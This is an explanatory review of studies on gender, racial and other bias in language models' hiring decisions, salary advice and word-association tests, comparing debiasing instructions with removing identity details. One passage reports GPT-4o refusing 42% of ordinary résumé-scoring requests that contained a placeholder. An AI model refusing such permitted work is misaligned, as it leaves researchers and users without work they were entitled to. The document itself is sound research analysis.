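A company could run a field test by adding the instruction to a random half of its real applications. Black and White applicants may differ in their qualifications, but the random split would make those differences about the same in both halves. Comparing the gap in acceptance rates between Black and White applicants across the two halves would therefore measure the effect of the instruction. If the company accepts about half of its applicants and has equal numbers of Black and White applicants, it would need roughly 38,000 applications to measure that effect to within 2 percentage points. Running copies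 of real applications through the model with the names swapped would need far fewer, but it would measure only the model's recommendations, not whom the company hired.

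## Salary estimates and pay advice

A yes-or-no answer can hide a small bias. If a model values one candidate at $81,000 and an otherwise identical one at $80,000, it will probably recommend hiring both, and the difference will appear only when someone asks for a figure. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) suggests this may be why Veldanda and colleagues found no racial or gender bias in résumé screening. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) likewise found salary negotiation advice to be a powerful indicator of bias.

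Pay also needs separate tests because pay bias can run in the opposite direction to hiring bias. Many models favour women when screening résumés but suggest lower pay for them. An instruction that makes a model more favourable to women could therefore reduce the pay gap while widening the hiring gap.

### Hired more often, offered less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 120 real résumés from 24 fields, including banking, teaching and aviation. The models were asked to rate each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them, and suggest an offer of total pay. One set of résumés used common men's or women's names, such as Jacob and Emily. The other used gender-neutral names, such as Riley, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the versions with pronouns.

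On average, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women lower salaries. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields. In the worst case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, despite a debiasing prompt.

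The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to give a reason for its answer. In the other, they wrote "You must uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" and asked for a fair evaluation. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant gender difference under each prompt, based on the paper's published tests.

| Question and cue | No addition | Give a reason | Diversity statement | Both |
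|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, names (6 models) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Hiring, pronouns (7 models) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Qualifications, names (6 models) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Qualifications, pronouns (7 models) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pay, names (6 models) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pay, pronouns (7 models) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

(The pay and qualification rows compare men with women. The hiring row for pronouns appears to include "they/them" as well.)

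The diversity statement did not change the number of models with a pay gap, but it roughly doubled the number with a hiring gap. For example, when the prompts used names, the p-value for GPT-3.5's hiring decisions fell from 0.012 to less than 10⁻²⁰. Since the models already tended to favour women in hiring, the statement probably strengthened that preference. With one of the debiasing prompts, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

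Asking the models for a reason made them stricter with everyone. They hired 15% fewer candidates with gendered names and 26% fewer with pronouns. When the prompt already included the diversity statement, the drops were 40% and 34%. An employer who added this request to make hiring fairer would also reject more applicants.

The researchers conclude that neither prompt works consistently, and the counts support this. However, their main measure of bias is 1 minus the p-value, which gives little information about the size of the bias. P-values of 0.01 and 10⁻²⁰ give scores of 0.99 and almost exactly 1, although the difference between groups may be many times larger in the second case. Their chart of pay offers does show the size of the differences, and it has no clear trend across the prompts either.

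There is weak evidence that prompts reduce pay gaps more when the demographic cue is clearer. With both additions, the number of models with a significant pay gap fell from five to three for pronouns but rose from two to four for names. But the diversity statement alone shows no such pattern, and the pronoun versions started with more bias. LLaMA 7B and Mistral, for example, had pay gaps about twice as large with pronouns as with names. All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024.

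### Hourly rates for freelancers

Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai tested firmer instructions on a much larger set of cases in *When AI Sets Wages*. They collected 60,000 profiles from a freelance platform, covering six kinds of work such as bookkeeping and graphic design, and asked eight models for an hourly rate. The models' average rates ranged from $30.72 to $45.77, while the rates set by people averaged $23.60.

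The researchers then changed one detail at a time. To signal gender, they added "Hi! My name is" and a common first name from the freelancer's country. For age, they added a sentence saying the freelancer was 22, 37 or 60. For location, they changed the country listed on the profile. They report detailed results for GPT-4o and say that the other models behaved similarly.

The names made no significant difference to the rates in any model or kind of work. In McGill University's *When AI is used to set wages, it sets them higher* (2025), Cohen calls this a rare bright spot. GPT-4o still showed no systematic gap when the prompt asked it to adjust the rate for gender. A gap appeared only when the prompt asserted that one gender charged much more and told the model to price accordingly. Women got $45.56 and men $37.29 when the prompt favoured women, and men got $44.35 and women $37.03 when it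 favoured men. GPT-4o could therefore tell gender from the names, so the lack of bias was not due to a weak cue.

Location and age did affect the rates, and the researchers tested two instructions against each. The mild one asked the model not to use the freelancer's location (or age) when setting the rate. The forceful one began with "IMPORTANT", said the trait should not affect the rate in any way, and called it critical "NOT" to use the trait and to price everyone the same. The table shows how much more GPT-4o recommended for the better-paid group. The location figures are for profiles that originally came from the Philippines.

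| Comparison | No instruction | Mild instruction | Forceful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States over Philippines | 106.6% | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Age 60 over age 22 | 46.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |

The forceful instruction reduced the location gap by 77% but the age gap by only 7%. The prompt stated both traits outright and the instructions had nearly the same wording, so an explicit cue does not guarantee that an instruction will work.

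With the mild instruction, most of the improvement for location came from higher pay for the lower-paid group. The average rate with a Philippine location rose from $19.07 to $24.70, while the rate with an American one fell only from $39.40 to $38.12. For age, the same request increased both rates, from $25.21 to $26.26 at age 22 and from $36.80 to $38.58 at age 60. (The paper also gives another pair of starting averages for age, but only this pair matches its 46% gap.)

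Cohen and colleagues suggest that the age bias is deeply embedded in the models' training. A simpler explanation is that the models used age to estimate experience. The rest of the prompt told them to set the rate using the freelancer's services, skills, experience level and location, but the researchers had removed every mention of experience from the profiles before adding the ages. Age was then one of the few remaining clues to experience, and a 60-year-old accountant probably does have more experience than a 22-year-old one.

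The location test has a similar problem because the prompt asked the model to consider location and then told it not to. This contradiction may account for some of the remaining 24.7%. The researchers could check both explanations by giving every profile the same years of experience and deleting the request to consider location. Before adding an instruction to ignore a trait, it's worth checking that the rest of the prompt doesn't ask the model to use it.

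### Giving the model a relevant number

Salinas and colleagues reduced bias with prompts that didn't mention fairness. They used 42 prompts to ask for advice about a person, using 40 different names for the person. In some prompts they asked what starting salary to offer a lawyer, a software developer or a security guard, and in others what to bid for someone's car or house. They ran each combination of prompt and name 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers.

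GPT-4's advice was usually worse for people with Black or female names, and worst for Black women. Adding descriptive details to the prompt, such as a job candidate's years of experience, had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the gaps. Adding a relevant number, such as the candidate's previous salary or a car's market value, removed the gaps in most scenarios. When the prompt included the car's market value, GPT-4 suggested almost identical bids whatever the seller's name.

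This probably worked because the model had less to guess. But using a previous salary is risky in practice. Salinas and colleagues gave every candidate for a job the same previous salary, whereas a real applicant whose last employer underpaid her would report a lower one. An employer could instead give the model the pay range for the job, which would provide a relevant number that doesn't reflect an earlier employer's bias. The researchers did not test this.

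### Where the model looks, and who it plays

Keita and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of a résumé the model is told to use. They had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. The models always received the full résumé, but the prompt asked for an estimate based on the name only, on the name and pronouns, or on the entire profile.

They also gave the models two roles. One was a regular recruiter who works under time pressure and has no training in reducing bias. The other was a senior expert who uses standardised methods and has had formal ethics or fairness training. The table shows how much higher the models' salary estimates were for the male versions.

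| Model | Recruiter, name only | Recruiter, entire profile | Senior expert, entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $2,297 | $1,130 | $829 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $1,774 | $899 | $756 |
| DeepSeek | $3,486 | $1,924 | $1,763 |
| Llama | $1,009 | $2,082 | $2,715 |
| Mistral | $4,846 | $2,088 | $2,301 |

With the entire profile, the male versions averaged higher salaries in every model and both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average. These gaps are smaller than the 5% at which European Union rules require employers to assess a pay gap they cannot justify.

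As one would expect, the gap was usually larger when the prompt told the model to use only the name than when it told the model to use the entire profile. This doesn't show that asking for the entire profile reduces bias, because the researchers didn't test a prompt without either instruction. The profile also contained gendered descriptions, which a model following the instruction to use all of it would take into account.

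The senior role is closer to a debiasing prompt, and its effects were small and mixed. Across the 15 combinations of model and request, it significantly narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in two, by between $250 and $1,004. With the entire profile, only GPT-3.5's change was significant. The role changed overall pay estimates more than it changed the gap, raising Llama's average by about 7% and lowering Mistral's by about 9%, though differences in how the researchers ran the models may have contributed. The two roles also differed in experience and working methods, so the results can't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness training.

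### Advice on what to ask for

Language models may give biased advice to people preparing for a negotiation. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran two experiments on this. In the first, they asked 6,000 open-ended questions about negotiating a job offer and stated the candidate's gender. The imaginary candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. On average, men were advised to ask for $2,408 more than otherwise identical women.

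The second experiment used first names and matching pronouns to signal gender, with 20,000 questions sent to each of four models. Salary targets were $5,820 higher on average for men than for women. This gap is more than twice the one found with explicit cues, but the two figures aren't comparable.

Only the second experiment covered four models, and their gaps varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,450, almost the same as in the first experiment. The tasks also differed, since the first experiment's prompts asked for general advice, while the second's asked for a target salary and a salary range, followed by a ranking of 25 other terms. Names with matching pronouns are also a stronger cue than names alone.

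The advice to women and men differed in more than salary. In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, the models gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and relocation help for men. These differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of the same terms as typical of a caregiver or a breadwinner.

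Born and colleagues tested no debiasing prompts. Equal salary targets alone would not show that such a prompt worked, because a model could suggest $120,000 to everyone and still advise women to bargain for flexible hours and men to bargain for shares. Some women would want that advice, but the study's prompts included no information about what the candidates wanted.

### Gaps that depend on the question

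Some pay questions produce almost no gender gap. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented profiles of workers in 41 occupations. For the 25 occupations with official pay figures for both sexes, men actually earned a median of $7,592 more than women. The median gap was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. The models may have based salary mainly on the job. As with the freelancers' names, a debiasing prompt would have had little to correct.

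Other traits can produce much larger differences. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine recent models for salary, pay rise, counter-offer and freelance price advice for technology workers in India. The prompts stated one detail about the worker, such as caste, religion, disability or whether they came from a city or a village. The suggested figures for two otherwise identical workers differed by 20.2% on average, from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. For most models, the largest differences were between urban and rural locations.

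The 20.2% is calculated without regard to which person got the higher figure, so it doesn't measure a gap between groups. The researchers also measured whether the models ranked the groups in the same order each time, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Even the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Sarvam and DeepSeek had larger differences but less consistent rankings. Some of the 20.2% may therefore come from models changing their figures whenever the wording changes. A control with an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, would show how much. A fairness instruction is unlikely to fix this instability, but averaging the answers to several versions of the question might.

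Nair and colleagues include tests of fairness instructions in an appendix, but draw no conclusions from them in the main paper. Apart from those tests, researchers have tried direct debiasing instructions on only three pay gaps. The instructions did not reliably reduce the gender gap in older models' salary offers. In freelance rates, they worked well on the location gap but not on the age gap. Researchers have not tested such instructions on the gender gaps in salary estimates and negotiation advice, or on the racial gaps that Salinas and colleagues found. The most useful next experiment would be to add a forceful debiasing instruction to Born and colleagues' salary question, once with the candidate's gender stated and once with only a name.

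## Instructions compared with removing the identity

An employer who can tell a model to ignore an applicant's gender can often delete the gender from the file instead. The instruction takes less work, and it would be just as effective if the model then answered as it would have without the information. Christian and Mazor tested whether models can do this, which people generally can't do. In research on hindsight bias, people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when researchers warn them about the error or pay them to pretend they don't know.

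### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor turned 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' 70 scenarios into templates, so that the versions of a scenario differed only in the person's stated race and gender and the matching grammar. Two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) made 520 prompts. In another 65 prompts, they left out race and gender and called the person "they". The answers to those 65 are the blinded decisions.

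They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, without an instruction and with each of three instructions. The first told the model not to discriminate by race or gender, the second told it to ignore both, and the third asked what it would have decided if it didn't know the person's race or gender. The table shows the average distance from the blinded decision, in log-odds.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
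|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| If you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction increased the distance in both models. "If you didn't know" is the closest to a request for the blinded decision, but it increased the distance the most, more than doubling GPT-4.1's and quadrupling Qwen's.

The same instructions look fairly useful when judged by the gaps between groups, which mostly shrank. But both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

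The gaps could shrink while the distances grew because the instructions changed the answers for everyone. Stating a race and gender already made Qwen's answers more favourable than its blinded ones, and each instruction made them more favourable still. GPT-4.1's answers also became more favourable on average when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender.

All of these cues were explicit, so by the blinded standard instructions can fail even when the model has nothing to infer.

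Some of the added distance may come simply from adding words to the prompt, because Christian and Mazor describe only one set of blinded answers, which the models gave without an instruction. With Qwen, they also supplied the opening words of the reply and changed them for two of the instructions. They couldn't do this with GPT-4.1, but its distances also grew, so the different openings can't be the whole explanation.

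The blinded prompts may not be perfectly neutral either. A model could take "they" to mean a non-binary person, and Claude 2 favoured non-binary people over men in the original scenarios. But every row of the table uses the same blinded answers, so this can't easily explain why the instructions increased the distance.

### How many decisions would change

Christian and Mazor don't count how often an instruction changed an answer from no to yes or from yes to no. Readers can't infer this from the distances, because even a large shift in log-odds changes few decisions if the answers were already almost certain.

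Close cases are different, as the next table shows with three hypothetical applicants whom a model would reject without knowing their identity. The table adds GPT-4.1's average distances to their log-odds.

| Blinded chance of a yes | No instruction (+3.85) | Don't discriminate (+4.85) | If you didn't know (+9.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1.5% | 42% | 66% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 11% | 91% |

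The model accepts the first applicant once it sees the identity, with or without an instruction. "Don't discriminate" changes the outcome only for the second. Its extra shift would generally matter only for applicants whose blinded chance of acceptance is between about 0.8% and 2.1%. With "If you didn't know", the model would also accept the third applicant, whom it would reject 999 times in 1,000 when blinded. Real cases don't all shift by the average amount, and some shift downwards, so the number of changed decisions depends on how many blinded answers were close.

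Christian and Mazor report that "if you didn't know" made a yes much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was no. Some decisions therefore almost certainly flipped, mostly in the applicant's favour. The researchers have published their scenarios, so the flips would be easy to count.

Individual scenarios also showed overcorrection that an average would hide. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log-odds without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 with the "if you didn't know" instruction. Centred on 50%, a gap of 1.95 would give women a 73% chance of the scholarship and men 27%. In the same scenario, Qwen changed from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

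Christian and Mazor say only that such reversals happened in a subset of cases. GPT-4.1's original bias of 0.67 is little more than twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance, especially since the example was picked from 65 scenarios. The biases under the instructions are between four and six times their standard errors, which makes them much harder to attribute to chance.

### Letting the model consult a blinded copy

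Christian and Mazor next showed the model the full scenario, asked it to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and then asked it to decide based on the rewrite alone, as if it had never seen the original. They inserted a correct rewrite instead of relying on the model's, so that a clumsy one couldn't affect the results.

This removed any detectable effect of race or gender in both models. But the distance from the blinded decision was 7.25 for GPT-4.1, about twice what it had been without an instruction, and 3.81 for Qwen, about three times. GPT-4.1 became more favourable to everyone and Qwen less favourable. The conversation included a clean version of the file, but it also still contained the original.

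The researchers then gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which could not see the conversation. The model could remove the race and gender from the scenario, send the result to the copy, read the answer and use it in its own reply.

The models seldom used the tool well without help. When the prompt told them to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. The rates were 35% and 8% with "if you didn't know", and near zero with "do not discriminate". With the first two prompts, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of its requests. Qwen left them in 78% and 65%. Sometimes a model sent the details but left out the question.

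To test the idea without these mistakes, the researchers supplied a correctly redacted request and the copy's answer. Both models then mostly followed the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, their decisions were closer to the blinded decision than they had been originally. No significant bias for or against any group remained.

The instructions worked once the model had the blinded answer, but removing the identity had already produced most of the reduction in bias. An employer whose software can remove identifying details from a file could send that file straight to the model and skip the other steps. The tool makes more sense in an open conversation, where nobody knows in advance which details need hiding, though each extra request takes time and costs money.

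A model can also overrule its copy. In a separate experiment on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor consider such overruling a point in the tool's favour, because it leaves a record that the model had the unbiased answer and rejected it, which an ordinary biased answer does not.

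### Disregarding a name or deleting it

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* made a similar comparison with an implicit cue, the candidate's first name. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare to the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

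Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. The researchers then explicitly told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the work history. The women's advantage fell only to 0.137 points, and the change was not statistically significant.

The researchers' conclusion that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction is slightly too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 points, about 42% of the original bias, to an increase of 0.021. The estimated bias fell in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and rose in Llama 3.3 70B, though these changes could be due to chance. With the instruction, all five models significantly favoured women, including Llama, whose bias had not been significant without it. The researchers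 tested only one wording, so another might work better.

For the comparison with removal, an automatic filter replaced each name with a placeholder and missed none. Among the four models in this part of the study, the women's advantage was 0.139 points with names included, and removing the names cut it by 0.135.

That near-total success was inevitable because the name was the only difference between the men's and women's versions. Without it, the two prompts were identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, 17% of identical pairs got different scores. The result shows that the filter worked, but it can't show how the models would treat a résumé with other signs of gender, such as the photograph that the study describes as part of the standard Japanese form.

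The male candidates' scores hardly changed when the filter removed the names, which suggests that the models had been adding points for women instead of taking points from men. Removing the names also didn't make the models noticeably stricter or more generous overall, unlike the instructions that Christian and Mazor tested.

GPT-4o is missing from the comparison because it refused 42% of the requests that contained a placeholder. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict between the model's safety filter and the placeholder, which labelled the candidate a private person. A plainer label, such as the "Candidate A" that Rozado used, might avoid the refusals.

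### What remains without a name

Removing a person's identity from a prompt works only if every cue to it is removed. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), most models slightly favoured women for promotions, university places and loans when the profiles had both a gender field and a matching name. Deleting the gender field reduced the preference but did not end it, probably because the names still indicated gender.

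Removing names also leaves other cues to identity. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and generated a résumé without a name for each. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Chinese candidate might speak Mandarin and Hokkien, and a Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque. Hobbies varied by gender, such as building computers for men and baking pastries for women. They made five versions of each résumé for every combination of gender and ethnic group (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), for a total of 4,100 résumés including the originals.

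The models tested could reliably identify the groups, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and reaches 1 when there are neither. In Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone gave a score of about 0.97 for ethnicity, but gender took more details to identify. The gender score was 0.47 with only languages, and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies too. An employer who deleted only the hobbies would therefore still leave a fairly strong signal of gender.

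Eighteen models chose between each of these résumés and the original without the added section. Chinese men did best and Indian candidates worst. The win rates of each model's best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When the models scored candidates one at a time, Chinese men again had the best average rank, and Malay women had the worst.

Some of this may not be ethnic bias. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club could suggest technical skill, but they point out that the ranking of groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the stated language, and the Chinese version won most often in all four. They had excluded jobs that required a particular language, but about 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin might still have counted as useful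 for dealing with customers.

The added section also changed individual scores, mostly in ways that did not favor one group over another. If it had no effect, every version of a résumé would have tied for the top score. Instead, a group's version reached the top score only about 30% of the time on average, and the best and worst groups differed by about 6 points.

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, and 32 volunteers could also identify nearly every candidate's gender and ethnicity from them. Real résumés usually contain weaker hints, so the experiment shows how badly anonymisation can fail but not how often it does. It also didn't test an instruction to disregard hobbies or languages, so it can't show whether a prompt would have helped with the hints that anonymisation left in.

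Ordinary adjectives can have a similar effect. Keita and colleagues found that masculine wording raised salary estimates even when the name, title and pronouns stayed the same, so deleting the name would not have removed that difference.

### Résumés that a model wrote

Gendered wording may become more common as applicants use language models to write their résumés. *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, followed résumés from writing to screening. The plan, which Elass (2024) registered in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, was to tell a model that the job seeker was a woman, tell it that the job seeker was a man, or leave gender out.

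According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers removed direct references to gender and trained a classifier to guess whether each résumé had been written for a man or a woman. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

An employer who removed the names from these résumés would not remove the influence of gender, because the applicant's gender had already affected what the model wrote. But a classifier's success doesn't prove that a screening model uses the same clues. The models also invented much of the content. Some of the differences between the generated résumés shrank when the researchers supplied more detail about education and experience, so an applicant who gives the model a full work history may get a less gendered result.

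A blinded comparison needs to look at each occupation separately, because an average can hide opposite biases. In the screening results, the average gap in scores across all occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, that the models penalised women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men, so the two biases cancelled out. The gap was about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Where women held less than 10% of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

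Instructions also worked poorly here. Carrasco Farré says that asking the models to be neutral was almost useless, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than was needed to close a 2.7% gap. Bot Mutiny gives a milder account, in which asking for neutrality left much of the bias in place. It also notes that stated gender and names did not always produce the same pattern, but neither account gives the effect of the neutrality request for each cue separately.

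An employer could respond by removing more of the text. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested this on 709,000 résumés from IT firms. They trained models to predict applicants' self-reported gender, then deleted the most revealing words in stages. This hid much of the gender information, but past a certain point their screening algorithm performed worse. The models in the other studies are newer and might be less affected by missing words.

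Rewriting clues to a person's identity may lose less information than deleting them. An employer who changes "captain of the women's football team" to "captain of a football team" on a résumé removes the clue to the applicant's gender but keeps the evidence of leadership, which would be lost if the whole phrase were cut. A language model could make such changes automatically, but someone would have to check its work, since GPT-4.1 and Qwen often left in a "he" or "she" when they prepared files for blinded copies of themselves.

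## Word-association tests and the effect of reasoning first

In its other sense, "implicit bias" means a stereotyped link that appears when a model pairs words. The best-known test of these associations comes from Bai and colleagues' *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

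### How the test works

The prompt gives a model two names or groups, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words from two topics, such as home and work. The model must write one of the two names or groups after each word. Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from tests that psychologists use on people. Nine concern race, four gender, three religion and five health, a category that includes age and weight.

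In one run, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave the girl five of the seven humanities and the boy five of the seven sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A perfectly stereotyped list scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and random sorting averages 0. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each person received, not the number in each topic. Both are seven here, but the two versions can give slightly different scores.)

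The eight models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. In the main run, Bai and colleagues found average scores from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models generally scored higher.

The strongest racial associations came from explicit cues. When choosing between the words "black" and "white", the models tended to assign unpleasant words to "black", with an average score of 0.71. When they chose between typically Black and White names, the average was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Scores for names were also unstable. GPT-4 scored 0.56 for Arab names in a pilot and −1 in the main run. The test therefore gives little evidence that names alone trigger racial stereotypes, although first names did trigger gender stereotypes about home and work in several models.

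### What GPT-4 did when asked directly

Bai and colleagues also gave GPT-4 more direct tests of bias, and it did well. For 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, it answered that there was not enough information. On the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues, it answered yes for 90.8% of people described as Black and 89.2% of those described as white. When names indicated race instead, the figures were 88.5% and 88.9%. Earlier research found that GPT-4 mostly refused to agree with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

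This contrast gave the paper its title, but Bai and colleagues ran these direct tests only on GPT-4. They found the associations in the other seven models but did not show that those models pass direct tests.

### Scores for newer models

Later studies found similar associations in newer models. Apsel and Jones repeated the test in 2026 on the 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias. The table compares their scores for models that answered without reasoning first to averages for the same 15 stereotypes, calculated from Bai and colleagues' published results.

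| Developer | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 0.55 | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 |

Only OpenAI's score fell, and that fall could be partly due to chance, because Apsel and Jones picked stereotypes on which the older models had scored high.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical settings, found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22 and DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47, so the larger model again had the stronger associations. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender"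 and positive ones with "cisgender". These newer models all date from 2024 or 2025.

### Whether a stereotyped pairing shows prejudice

The prompt asks for an association, so a model that gives the usual one may just be doing the task. Only a stereotype connects the words about home and work to Julia or Ben, so anyone looking for a rule for sorting them will find the stereotype first. The prompt also doesn't offer "neither" as an answer. When people did a similar task in the study of Straattaal, most of their completed tests also followed the stereotype perfectly.

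In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues that such pairings are unsurprising, because training a model to avoid offensive output mainly changes its responses to the kinds of prompt the training covered. Some of these links are also useful. A model should probably associate yoga more with women than with men if more women do it, and it needs to know a stereotype to explain one. She suggests judging bias on tasks people are likely to give a model, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the results with alternatives such as human judgment alone.

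Research on ordinary words supports this objection. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) reviews evidence that stereotyped associations follow patterns in everyday text. For example, words for women appear more often near words about nursing, and words for men near words about doctors. Words unrelated to people show similar patterns. "Cause" usually comes before something bad, such as damage, and "restore" before something good, such as peace. People rate both words as neutral, but on indirect tests they link "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good things.

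Apsel and Jones found that language models do this too. The models didn't rate the two kinds of word significantly differently, but they tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. A positive score can therefore come from word patterns alone, without prejudice. Some of the scores for "black" and "dark" may reflect the words' use to describe gloom and evil rather than people.

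An association learned from ordinary text could still do harm, for example by affecting who gets a job. But a word-association score can't establish that it does, so concern about these associations has to rest on evidence from actual decisions.

### From pairings to decisions

Bai and colleagues built a decision task to match each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on home and which should lead one on management. In another, it writes profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and matches them to jobs as a secretary and an executive. The researchers asked what people should do, so that a stereotyped answer couldn't be excused as a description of the world.

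Overall, the models' decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than they favoured it, though the bias was weaker than in the word pairings. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job and the White candidate for the executive's. This doesn't contradict the hiring studies in which models favoured Black applicants, because here the models had to give each candidate one of the jobs, not decide whether to hire them.

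To relate the two tasks, the researchers had GPT-4 pair the words and then make the corresponding decision in the same prompt. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a disadvantaging decision by 2.68. In their fitted model, the chance of such a decision is about 61% when the score is 0 and 81% when it is 1. The score and the decision are related, but only loosely, with a correlation of 0.35 across individual prompts.

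The link may be weaker in ordinary use than it appears in this design. GPT-4 chose who should lead the workshop on home just after writing "home – Julia", so it may have been staying consistent with its own list. The decisions also reused the words from the test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would measure the associations in one conversation and ask for a decision on a realistic file in another.

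Some of the tasks are also far from real decisions. In a task about a drawing competition, GPT-4 treated "Black" as a contestant's name and suggested that he draw "tragic" because of his "affinity for deeper, more reflective themes", which it had made up when it wrote his profile. An employer would normally have facts about the applicant, and in ImplicitBBQ almost all the bias disappeared when the text contained the answer.

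The link weakened when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. Bai and colleagues had it pair the words, write one profile and answer yes or no to one proposal. It answered yes for 94% of women leading a workshop on careers, compared with 100% of men. For science classes, the published chart shows the opposite of the stereotype, with a yes for 91% of women but only 18% of men. GPT-4 also answered yes for only 5% of men taking humanities classes, so something odd about the male prompts may explain this result. Still, it clearly associated boys with science in the main test, and its yes-or-no answers didn't follow that association. As in Rozado's study of CVs, the results depended heavily on whether the model was asked to compare two people.

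### Telling the model to treat people equally

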